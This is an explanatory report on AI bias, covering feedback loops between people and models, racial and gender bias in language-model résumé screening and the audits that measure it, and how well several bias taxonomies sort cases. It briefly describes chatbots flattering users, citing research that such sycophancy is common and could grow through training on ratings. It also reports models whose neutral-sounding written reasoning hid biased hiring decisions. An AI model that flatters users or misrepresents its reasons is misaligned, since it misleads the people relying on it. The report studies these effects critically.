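A feedback loop can also include the people who use a system. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

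The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It answered "more sad" 65% of the time. Schwartz and colleagues call this amplification bias and classify it as statistical, although the original bias was human.

The model amplified the lean because people's answers were often wrong. When the researchers trained it on correct answers and switched enough of them to create a 3-point lean, its own lean was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. Nothing in the pictures could help it predict random answers, so it did best by always choosing the more common one. The participants' answers, 63% of which were correct, were between these two cases.

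Next, 50 new people judged 300 sets each and saw the model's answer after giving their own. They could then change their answer, and did so in about a third of the cases where the model disagreed. But the researchers were mainly interested in the first answers. The share of these that were "more sad" was 50% before the model was introduced, 51% in the first block of trials with it, and 61% in the last. Besides accepting some of the model's individual recommendations, people had therefore begun to judge new faces as it did.

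For comparison, the researchers replaced the model with people. Another 50 participants studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group. A final group saw these participants' answers and changed their minds in only 11% of disagreements. Their own judgments did not become significantly more biased.

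The model's answers were more lopsided than people's, and participants also knew the answers came from an AI. The researchers told some groups the wrong source to separate the effects of these two factors.

| Answers came from | Participants were told | Increase in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | AI | 6.4 points |
| Model | Another person | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points (not significant) |

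A statistical bias made the model's answers more extreme, and a human bias led people to give those answers more weight when they were labeled as AI. This is not necessarily irrational, because someone who believes a model is better at a task has good reason to learn from it.

Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men, although only 44% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race. Participants chose which of six people, each with a different combination of race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% of the time afterward. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%. Part of the bias was systemic from the start,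 because the generator had learned from pictures of a society in which white men hold many of the best-paid jobs.

### How far the loop goes

Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but they tested only one round of the feedback loop. They never retrained the model on the last group's answers, so the experiments don't show how large the bias would become after several rounds. They also didn't measure how long the bias lasted once people stopped using the model, which they say needs further research.

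Some evidence suggests that such a bias can fade. The first group answered "more sad" 57% of the time in the first block of trials but only 52% after that, without any feedback. Two later groups also started with a bias that disappeared with practice, before they saw anyone else's answers. A model trained only on people's later answers would have had less bias to amplify.

People also learn from an accurate system. In one task, 120 participants watched moving dots and estimated what percentage were going to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their estimates by only 2 points, though the effect grew in a follow-up where people used only that algorithm. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally strong when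 the researchers measured them on a common scale.

More recent work looks at chatbots, which can lean toward whatever the user already believes. Dohnány et al. argue that in long conversations, a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases can reinforce each other. Their framework is theoretical, but there is experimental evidence for part of it. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 article in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering answers are common across leading models. Such answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and can also make them trust and prefer the chatbot more. If a developer trains the next version on users' ratings, that preference could produce more flattery.

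## Language models that assess people

Training on users' ratings is only one way a chatbot can become biased. Its underlying language model learns from text in several stages, each of which can affect what it writes about a person. Employers can use such a model without any records of their own. The call center could paste in an applicant's résumé, ask whether to interview her, and get an answer with reasons. The legal stakes of automated screening are already high. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

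### Where a model's preferences come from

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they collect a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model until it predicts well how each passage continues. If the nurses in that text are usually women, the model learns to expect "she" after "the nurse said that". Stereotypes in the text introduce systemic bias into the model because they reflect how a society has treated and described people.

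Developers also decide which text to keep, and this can add statistical bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that developers' filters disproportionately remove African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The dialect makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

A pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In the next stage, raters choose the better of two answers. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' prejudices are a human bias. If few raters come from a particular group, the ratings also have a statistical bias.

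*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on answers that people had already compared. The models' scores matched the human choices 4 percentage points less often on average when software translated the questions and answers into African American English. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but scored the answer that gave out a PIN higher after translation.

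All 17 reward models also scored the mainstream answers higher than the translated ones. The translations may have been awkward, which weakens this as evidence of prejudice. On texts written by people, only six reward models significantly preferred mainstream English, while nine preferred African American English. Most of those texts were originally tweets in African American English, so this time the mainstream versions were the translations. A preference for original text over translated text could explain part of both results.

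Finally, the company that deploys the model writes its instructions, such as "act as a recruiter and choose only the best candidates". These can carry systemic bias from the company's norms or human bias from the assumptions of whoever wrote them. The company's other documents, such as job ads, can also introduce bias. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in job ads from 1 to 10. When the ads used coded language that discourages some applicants, models playing Black job seekers gave the lowest scores, about 6.8 for both women and men.

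### Auditing without a right answer

Researchers could check the health-care algorithm by counting patients' illnesses. But nobody can look up the correct answer to "Should we interview this person?", so researchers have no true value to put into the formula for bias. Schwartz and colleagues list the lack of known correct answers among the common problems in testing AI systems.

Researchers give a model two versions of an application that differ only in a name, a dialect or a stated trait, and count how often its answer changes. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious applications to employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites one such experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

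Suppose a researcher makes two versions of each of 1,000 résumés, one with a typically white name and one with a typically Black name. The researcher then uses a model to screen each version for an interview.

| | Black name: interview | Black name: reject |
|---|---|---|
| White name: interview | 520 | 50 |
| White name: reject | 30 | 400 |

The model accepts 570 résumés with white names and 550 with Black names, a gap of 2 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 80 pairs in which the model accepted one résumé and rejected the other. If neither group of names had an advantage, those pairs would tend to split evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

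The ratio of the two selection rates is 0.96, so an employer using this model would easily pass the four-fifths rule. Yet the model's answer differed between versions for 80 of the 1,000 résumés. Some of these differences may be unrelated to the names, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The researcher can estimate how many by sending the same version twice.

An audit of this kind measures a difference between answers but doesn't measure whether either answer is right. If half of the 520 candidates accepted under both names couldn't do the job, the audit would not detect it. The gap also doesn't show whether the model penalizes one name or rewards the other.

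*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés with no name. A Gemini model gave an underqualified résumé a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. A Claude model gave a well-qualified résumé a higher score with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. Comparing only two named versions could miss effects like these.

### Two findings from 2024

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) audited three models that turn a text into a list of numbers, much as a face matcher does with a photograph. They added names to 554 résumés, then compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés whose numbers were most similar to the description's. Then, for each model and occupation, they tested whether one group's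 names appeared significantly more often among the selected résumés.

White names had the advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names had the advantage over Black men's names in every test that compared the two. These figures are shares of tests, so they don't measure how much more likely a white applicant was to be selected.

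The result also depended on how common the names were. In the main tests, Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they used equally common names instead, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from how the models handled rare names, which is a statistical bias. This bias could still disadvantage Black applicants, since names do differ in frequency, but a developer looking only for racial stereotypes might miss the cause.

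Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues' *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024) tested how language models judge speakers by dialect, without using names or mentioning race. The researchers took tweets in African American English and standardized American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They placed each tweet in a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability each model assigned to various next words. They tested 12 versions of five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4. If "intelligent" was less probable after the first tweet than after the second, the model associated intelligence less with African American English.

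The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they chose conviction 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standardized English. For defendants convicted of murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 22.8% if it was in standardized English. No court would decide a case this way, so the figures are better evidence of what the models associated with the dialect than of how they would act in a real trial. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more prejudice against it, so poor comprehension doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers also tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, and concluded that a general aversion to nonstandard English did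 not adequately explain it either.

Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. They rated the adjectives each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt mentioned African Americans openly, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect indicated race, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a significant change. Their explanation is that developers know to look for open racism, while the usual datasets of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. This is plausible, but they compared only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.

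### Names in newer models

Audits of newer models mostly have not found the old preference for white names. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 6,006 real job postings for entry-level work. For each posting, they created four pairs of candidates who differed only in having a distinctively white or Black name, and asked each model whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. They ran a similar test with men's and women's names on 13 of the models. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for five of the models. A positive number means that white candidates, or men, had the advantage.

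| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favored white candidates or men. The 13 models released since then either showed no significant racial gap or favored Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Most also favored women, and the largest gap was 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. (Once the number of models is taken into account, chance could explain all the gaps of 0.37 points or less in the table.)

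Gao and colleagues think that later training on human preferences and values reversed the bias and then brought OpenAI's models close to neutral. Their audit can't confirm this because it tested only finished models. It also used only one model as the "before" in its comparison.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five larger and newer models, three of them commercial (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two that anyone can download (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). The models rated job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant gap after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.05 points higher than white applicants, but this gap did not meet the corrected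 threshold for significance.

The researchers planted biases in the rankings to check that the method could detect them. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. A larger follow-up ruled out all but a very small penalty for Black applicants in hiring rankings. The evidence for lending and medical rankings is less precise.

This doesn't contradict the gaps that Gao and colleagues found. Qwen3.5 was in both audits and favored Black candidates by 1.04 points in the earlier one. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged five models, so a gap of that size in one of them would move the average by only about 0.2 points.

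They also found that the test itself can affect the result. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, at least as much as any demographic group gained or lost in the rankings. When the four candidates had identical applications and differed only in race, the models always ranked them equally. When asked about the purpose of the request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of these cases. But they also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby or neighborhood differed, so the ties are not evidence that the models were hiding a preference. To get usable rankings, the researchers had to mix stronger and weaker applications, giving each race an equal share of both. The models then mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time.

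An audit can easily go wrong, as one of the researchers' own checks shows. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to white applicants', but in that part of the experiment the Black names had ended up on weaker applications. Comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

### Dialect, character and pay

These audits suggest that the problem has mostly gone away, but they signaled race only through names. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using both names and dialect. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts.

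All 19 models were more likely to call a person hireable when an otherwise identical biography had a Black name instead of a white one, by 3.1 percentage points on average. But all 19 were less likely to call someone hireable when the same self-introduction was written in African American English instead of standard English, by 30.5 points on average, a gap that was statistically significant for 14 models. The prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 has therefore persisted in much newer models.

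The two gaps are not directly comparable because one test changed a name and the other changed whole sentences. Törnberg also used only 15 self-introductions in the dialect test and did not include other nonstandard dialects. The models were much less likely to describe the texts in African American English as professional in tone, which may partly reflect what employers expect in an application. The difference in hireability is harder to justify, since both versions gave the same information about the person.

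Eighteen of the 19 models were also less likely to call people with Black names self-disciplined, by 6 points on average, though the gap was significant for only seven. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected lower hiring scores for Black names, the bias that is easiest to test, and left less visible biases alone. The results fit this explanation, but Törnberg did not examine how the developers trained their models.

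Salary estimates and interview decisions can also favor different genders. Keita and colleagues gave 2,484 résumés to five mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5. Every model's average salary estimate was higher for the male version of a résumé, by 1.0% to 2.8%. For GPT-4o-mini acting as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favored women for interviews, so an audit of interview decisions alone could make a model look more favorable to women than it is.

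The male and female résumés also used different descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A smaller test separated the two effects. Where the researchers could detect an effect from names, titles and pronouns, these accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. People tend to describe men and women in these terms, so a model that rewards "decisive" can pass on a human bias even if it ignores the applicant's name.

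### What the employer adds

Whether a model treats groups equally can depend on its instructions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with short, simple hiring prompts and told the models not to discriminate. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little bias. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

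Although the models were still instructed not to discriminate, they consistently favored Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps of up to 12 percentage points in the share they would interview. The models justified their decisions in neutral terms, so their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

Removing names from résumés would not necessarily prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks added membership in an alumni network to anonymous résumés, either at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or at a mostly white university, such as Georgetown or Emory. This was enough to produce a bias. A college can also suggest prestige or location, so race may not explain the whole difference.

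An employer that relied on a developer's test with a simple prompt could miss all of this. Its recruiters may not correct the result either, since participants in the University of Washington experiment closely followed biased recommendations.

### NIST's concerns in 2022

One of Schwartz and colleagues' two main concerns about language models was the training text. Developers often took it from the internet without careful selection, and it had known gender, racial, cultural and socioeconomic biases. Such text increases aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data itself, for example from disagreement over the right label.

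The second was epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the model. A large language model can have trillions of parameters, the numbers that developers adjust during training. Many combinations may fit the training text about equally well, and training finds only one. Developers also round the numbers to save memory, which can make the model's behavior less predictable.

Random differences between training runs can turn into bias once a company chooses a model, even though they are not bias in the statistician's sense. Suppose a developer trains ten models on the same text from different random starting points. Some favor group A by 2 percentage points, others favor group B by the same amount, and the average gap is zero. An employer uses only one of them, so that model's random gap becomes a systematic error in hiring. If 50,000 people from group B apply and the bias lowers the share who get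 interviews by 2 percentage points, about 1,000 of them miss out on an interview.

The findings on dialect support the first concern. All 19 models, from nine organizations, lean the same way, probably because of something they share, such as similar text from the web. Random differences in training would not produce such a consistent pattern. The effects of names vary more between models. Llama 3.1 8B favored Black candidates by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant racial gap. Chance in training, the models' sizes and the data Meta used could all have contributed to that difference. To separate these causes, researchers would need several models that differed only in their random starting points.

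Schwartz and colleagues also warned that datasets chosen to promote particular values might reduce one bias and introduce another. If Törnberg is right about overcorrection, something similar happened with names. Schwartz and colleagues do not discuss training on human ratings in their passage on language models, though much of the correction probably took place there.

### Can anyone trace the source?

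Researchers can sometimes isolate a stage by changing it and keeping the others fixed. Karvonen and Marks did this with the employer's instructions, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) did it with the ratings stage. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. Reward models built from Meta's Llama expressed systematically different values from those built from Google's Gemma, and the differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of data. A preference that seems to come from human raters may therefore come from pretraining.

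Even a successful test of this kind may not show how much each stage contributed. Suppose a model has a 10-point gap only when it has been trained on ratings and also reads a description of the company's culture. Removing either the ratings or the description eliminates the whole gap, so the developer or the employer could remove it alone, but there is no sensible way to divide it between them.

Assigning an output to a category of bias is hard because the same output can have an innocent explanation. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of a system that represents words as lists of numbers and can do arithmetic with them. Subtracting "father" from "doctor" and adding "mother" might give "nurse". This could reflect a history of keeping women out of medicine, which would be systemic bias. It could also happen because "nurse" is a verb meaning to breastfeed. The output alone doesn't show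 which explanation is right, and both could be true.

A developer may be able to reduce a bias without knowing its origin. Karvonen and Marks recorded the numbers inside a model as it processed prompts about Black and white people, and found a direction along which the two groups' numbers differed on average. Suppose the averages along that direction are 3 for one group and −1 for the other. The researchers would set the value to the midpoint, 1, for every applicant, so that this part of the model's calculations no longer distinguished the groups. In their tests, this usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5, even when the only clue to race was the applicant's college. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, which an employer using a commercial chatbot normally doesn't have.

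## What the cases share and how well the categories sort them

The table compares the main example from each of the six cases. "Ordinary accuracy test" here means checking all the outputs together against the recorded answers.

| Case | Where the skew originates | Categories | Standard of comparison | Would an ordinary accuracy test reveal it? | Where it enters the decision | Correction tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
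| Health-care risk score | Unequal access to care; cost as the label | Systemic, statistical | How ill patients were | No, the score predicted cost well | Ranking of patients for extra care | A label combining health and cost cut the gap by 84% |
| Face recognition | Probably too few faces from some groups in training | Statistical; human when police trust a false match | Known identity of each person | No, unless testers split the results by group | List of possible matches | A higher threshold, soon reversed; new software |
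| Hiring recommendations | Biased advice, which reviewers followed | Human | Even treatment of equally good candidates | No, because neither choice was less accurate | Reviewer's choice of whom to interview | A test of implicit bias beforehand, with weak results |
| Criminal risk score | Unequal rates of new arrests, with disputed causes | Systemic and statistical, to an unknown extent | New arrests within two years | No, overall accuracy was similar for both groups | Score that the judge sees | Similar shares of high ratings, in a researchers' model |
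| Predictive policing | Past patrols, which shaped the crime records | All three | Drug use estimated from a survey | No, new records seem to confirm the old ones | Choice of where to patrol | Leaving out some discovered crimes, in simulations |
| Language models | Training text, raters' choices, employers' instructions | Possibly all three | Answer to the same application with another name or dialect | No, nobody knows the correct answer | Recommendation to interview | Training on human ratings; changing values inside the model |

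### How the categories differ in practice

A single overall accuracy figure would not have revealed the problem in any of these cases. In face recognition, reporting error rates separately for each group was enough, because testers knew who was in every photograph. Separate error rates also revealed a gap in COMPAS, the criminal risk score, but people still disagree about whether that gap makes the score unfair. In health care, even the separate figures looked fine, because the predictions were checked against recorded costs that reflected the same disadvantage.

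Statistical bias usually comes from a choice of data or formula within a project, and it changes the output itself. Every police force that uses the same face matcher at the same threshold gets the same bias. This makes statistical bias the easiest kind to measure, provided someone has the correct answers to compare against, and often the easiest to reduce.

Systemic bias begins in institutions, often long before anyone plans to use AI. It can reach the output through records that accurately describe what an institution did. The hospital did spend less on Black patients, and the Oakland police did make the arrests in their files. To look for systemic bias, researchers needed outside measurements, such as blood tests or a national survey of drug use. Such measurements can also count against a suspicion of bias, as when crime victims' descriptions of violent offenders roughly matched the racial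 makeup of arrests.

Human bias can enter through labels and design choices, or when someone acts on the output. To find bias in how people use the output, an employer has to check many of its reviewers' decisions as well as the software.

None of the corrections in the table changed the social conditions behind a bias. Most of the evidence about these corrections comes from experiments and simulations, and only the higher police threshold and the training on human ratings had reached real users.

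### One bias in two categories

Several rows of the table list more than one category because "systemic" refers to a cause in society, while "statistical" refers to a fault in data or computation. Both labels can apply to the same hospital.

The overlap between categories may extend to most biased data. *Biases in AI* divides AI bias into input bias in the training data, system bias in the design of the algorithm, and application bias in its use. It adds that input biases come from human, social or organizational biases. If that is right, much of what Schwartz and colleagues call statistical bias also belongs in one of their other two categories.

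In face recognition, a single set of unrepresentative photographs can fit all three categories. Vakali and Tantalaki trace such photographs to developers' mental shortcuts, which makes the bias human in origin and statistical in effect. Schwartz and colleagues mention unrepresentative training data in a passage headed "systemic".

Researchers also disagree about where to put historical bias. Vakali and Tantalaki list it as computational, but their description is much like Schwartz and colleagues' description of systemic bias, including the point that it arises when the majority follows "existing rules or norms". Two auditors using nearly the same definition could therefore put the same case in different categories.

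In a public comment on NIST's 2021 draft, Bayana Corporation listed nine terms, among others, for the biases it had identified in health care. Three of them were systemic, institutional and historical bias, which Schwartz and colleagues treat as synonyms in their main text. Another two, inherited bias and error propagation, have the same definition in the final glossary. That leaves six distinct labels, and it's hard to see how the three extra ones would have changed what the company did.

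One way to check a classification is to ask what change would have removed the bias. Equal access to care would have removed most of the bias in the health-care score, and a label that measured illness better did remove most of it, so "systemic" and "statistical" both fit. Better training photographs might have closed much of the gap in face recognition without any change in society, so "statistical" is the better name for that case. In the University of Washington hiring experiment, reviewers could have chosen evenly however biased the advice was, so "human" fits. For COMPAS, the answer depends on how much of the gap in new arrests comes from policing, which nobody knows.

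COMPAS also raises the possibility of a bias that fits none of the categories. Suppose arrest records were perfect, a score was correct about everyone's risk, and judges used it as intended. If young defendants were group A in the earlier example of base rates and older defendants were group B, the false positive rates would again be 40% and 17%. Young defendants who would not reoffend would be more than twice as likely to be flagged as older defendants who would not, even though the data had no faults and nobody misjudged anything.

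If this is systemic bias because the court's reliance on the score is an institutional practice that disadvantages the young, then so is charging young drivers more for car insurance, and so is nearly any other use of an accurate risk score. One could instead say that it isn't bias at all, but then one could say the same of any part of the racial gap in COMPAS that reflects real differences in risk. We can't use the categories to decide whether that would be right.

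### Why overlap may not matter

Schwartz and colleagues chose these categories to help people understand AI bias "beyond the computational realm" and begin to see how different biases interact. NIST described the publication's core message as a recommendation to look more widely for sources of bias than before. Under the paper's definitions, systemic and statistical biases both appear in the same datasets, so the categories partly overlapped from the start.

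Overlap between the categories does little harm for that purpose. An engineer who knows both that cost is a poor label and why will also be suspicious of diagnoses as a replacement label.

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, defend the overlap between types in their classification by comparing the types to rights. One act can violate both a legal right and a human right, but it's still useful to know which rights are involved, because they call for different responses. The argument works for the NIST categories too. The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm could change the label, but only hospitals, insurers and governments could do much about access to care.

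The defense is weaker for the tree of 51 types, which puts each type on a single branch. Feedback loops, for example, are under statistical bias, so an auditor who looks up the term there would not learn that a police department's patrol habits and its officers' expectations can both contribute to the loop.

Because the categories overlap, they are also unsuitable for dividing up blame. The table of cases lists systemic bias four times, statistical bias five times and human bias four times, for a total of 13 entries across six cases. If a company reported that 40% of its bias was systemic, it would have to explain how it had counted a case like the health-care score.

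### Other ways to classify biased face recognition

Researchers have sorted bias in several other ways. Face recognition is a good case for comparing these categorizations because it involves training data, testing, a choice of threshold and a person who acts on the result.

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed one of the earliest classifications of bias in computer systems. Preexisting bias comes from society or from individuals before anyone builds the system. Technical bias comes from technical limits and design decisions, and emergent bias appears only once people use the system. Suppose a company develops a face matcher in a country where nearly everyone is white, and it works well there. A police force elsewhere then buys it and uses the same code on a different population, where it produces many more false matches for Black residents.

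Friedman and Nissenbaum's classification makes this change of setting easy to notice because emergent bias is one of its three kinds, while in the NIST tree it is one of 24 statistical types. But their category of preexisting bias covers both individual prejudice and social institutions, which the NIST categories separate. It is also a poor fit for a detective who has no prejudice but trusts the software too much.

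Harini Suresh and John Guttag's 2021 classification follows a machine learning project from the state of the world before data collection to the use of the finished model. They identify seven sources of harm: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias. Vakali and Tantalaki use almost the same list. Suresh and Guttag's classification resembles the stages in Schwartz and colleagues' 2021 draft but divides the work more finely.

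For face recognition, the most useful distinction is between representation bias, which concerns the training photographs, and evaluation bias, which can occur when the test photographs include too few people from a group. Suppose a gender classifier gets 1% of lighter-skinned faces and 20% of darker-skinned faces wrong. One of the older test sets that Buolamwini and Gebru examined was 86% lighter-skinned. On a set with that mix, the classifier's overall error rate would be:

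0.86 × 1% + 0.14 × 20% = 3.7%

With equal numbers of both, it would be 10.5%. Collecting better training photographs would improve the classifier, but the company might never see the need if it kept the old test set. The NIST tree lists both problems under "selection and sampling", so an engineer can't tell from the category's name which dataset to fix.

Deployment bias also describes the arrest of Robert Williams well. It arises when people use a model for a problem it was not designed to solve. The matcher found faces that looked like the thief's, and the detective treated one of them as the thief's. The list is less helpful for explaining why British police leaders returned to a lower threshold after forces complained of losing leads. One could also call that deployment bias, but the name leaves out the pressure on the police to produce suspects.

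The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, classifies biases in a way that covers such pressures. In *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook for civil servants, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) sort biases into four areas called world, data, design and ecosystem. "World" means the social and historical conditions that exist before an AI project starts. "Ecosystem" means the economic, legal, cultural and political structures that influence what people build and who benefits from it. A fifth group covers cognitive biases that can occur in any of the other four.

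Past policing that affected whose photographs are in the custody database would fall under "world", unrepresentative training photographs under "data", and a test that reported only overall accuracy under "design". The British government's continued use of 2020 software when newer versions were available would fit best under "ecosystem". NIST's systemic category would cover both the past policing and the purchasing decision, although the decision is much easier for a minister to change.

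The difference in scope is clearest in the definitions. The workbook defines institutional bias in almost the same words NIST uses for systemic bias, but institutional bias is only one of three biases in the workbook's "world" group, next to historical bias and structural racism. The workbook also describes biases in the ecosystem that have little to do with faulty data, such as "de-agentification bias", in which the people a system affects have no say in it and lack the resources or political influence to detect its biases and force a correction. People wrongly returned by a police search may be in this position, since they may never learn that it happened.

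Leslie and colleagues also include distrust of automation, which is not among the 51 types in the NIST tree. A police operator who dismissed every correct match because he disliked computers would be making this mistake. But their classification also has overlaps. They put excessive trust in automation under design, although it is a human attitude, and the McNamara fallacy under ecosystem, although it is a belief about numbers.

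### Bias as a broken symmetry

The classifications so far mostly sort bias by where it comes from, but Waters and Honenberger also sort it by what is wrong with it. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". By this definition, much bias is harmless. For example, hospital data that show more prostate cancer in men than in women are asymmetrical, but a model must reflect that difference to be useful.

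They argue that people have three main reasons to object to an asymmetry. It can make the system represent something inaccurately, treat people unfairly, or depart from a valid ideal of how to reason or decide. A false match between two strangers is an inaccurate representation. If false matches happen much more often to Black women than to white men, the system also treats people unfairly. The detective in the Williams case departed from a sound way of weighing evidence when he treated the contractor's choice from the lineup as independent of the software's.

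These three problems can occur separately. A matcher that returned the wrong person equally often in every group would still be inaccurate. Better training data could fix both the inaccuracy and any uneven error rates without improving the detective's reasoning. An auditor could use the NIST categories to find every source of these problems and still not know which of the resulting differences to object to.

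Under Waters and Honenberger's definition, people also have to say which symmetry they want. A police force can use the same match threshold for everyone and accept unequal false match rates, or use different thresholds to equalize the rates. Each option breaks one symmetry to keep the other, so calling either one "unbiased" is incomplete. I think this is the definition's most useful contribution, though it doesn't establish which symmetry matters more.

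In discussing COMPAS, Waters and Honenberger classify a higher false positive rate for Black defendants as unacceptable and recommend reducing or ending the use of such a model until someone corrects it. They also accept that an imperfect score usually cannot satisfy every measure of fairness, and they suggest equal error rates as the better measure for pretrial release decisions. That choice is defensible, but it comes from a judgment about the harm of wrongly detaining people, not from the definition of bias.

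They also mix up two measures when they write that COMPAS satisfied the "sufficiency" criterion because its overall accuracy was similar for both groups. Sufficiency means that the same score or flag is equally informative for each group, and a tool can have equal accuracy without it. (COMPAS came close on both, so the slip does not change their conclusion.)

Their third reason is the least precise. At one point it covers only departures from an ideal of reasoning or processing, such as the rules of logic or probability. Later it covers any harm to a desirable feature of the system, including its efficiency and the public's trust in it. Under the wider version, almost any complaint about an AI system could count as a complaint about bias.

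### Has anyone tested the NIST categories?

*Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, a review of ways to assess medical AI research, lists Schwartz et al.'s publication as one of three "very relevant" papers on bias. But a brief search found no study that sorts a set of AI systems or incidents into the three categories, so this report has no counts for each category and no figures for how often two people would classify the same case alike.

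The closest study uses different categories from Schwartz et al.'s. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reviewed research on AI for medical diagnosis and classified each instance of bias. Data representation accounted for 38% of the instances, algorithmic design for 21%, label and annotation bias for 19%, deployment and feedback effects for 12%, and gaps in evaluation or reporting for 10%.

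The review's percentages measure how often researchers reported each source of bias, not how much harm it did, and the review warns against reading them as shares of the harm. Adding the first two figures therefore doesn't show that statistical bias causes about 59% of the problem. One badly chosen label could affect more patients than a dozen small sampling problems. The label category would also be hard to translate into NIST's terms, since a bad label can come from an annotator's prejudice, an institution's habits or a poor choice of measure.

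*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* counted published reviews by the level of bias they discussed. Six dealt with people and their interaction with AI, three with algorithms and one with data, while two did not specify a level. Data ranked first in the diagnostic review but last in this one, probably because that review collected studies of diagnostic models and this one collected reviews about human thinking. Neither ranking therefore shows which source of bias is most common.

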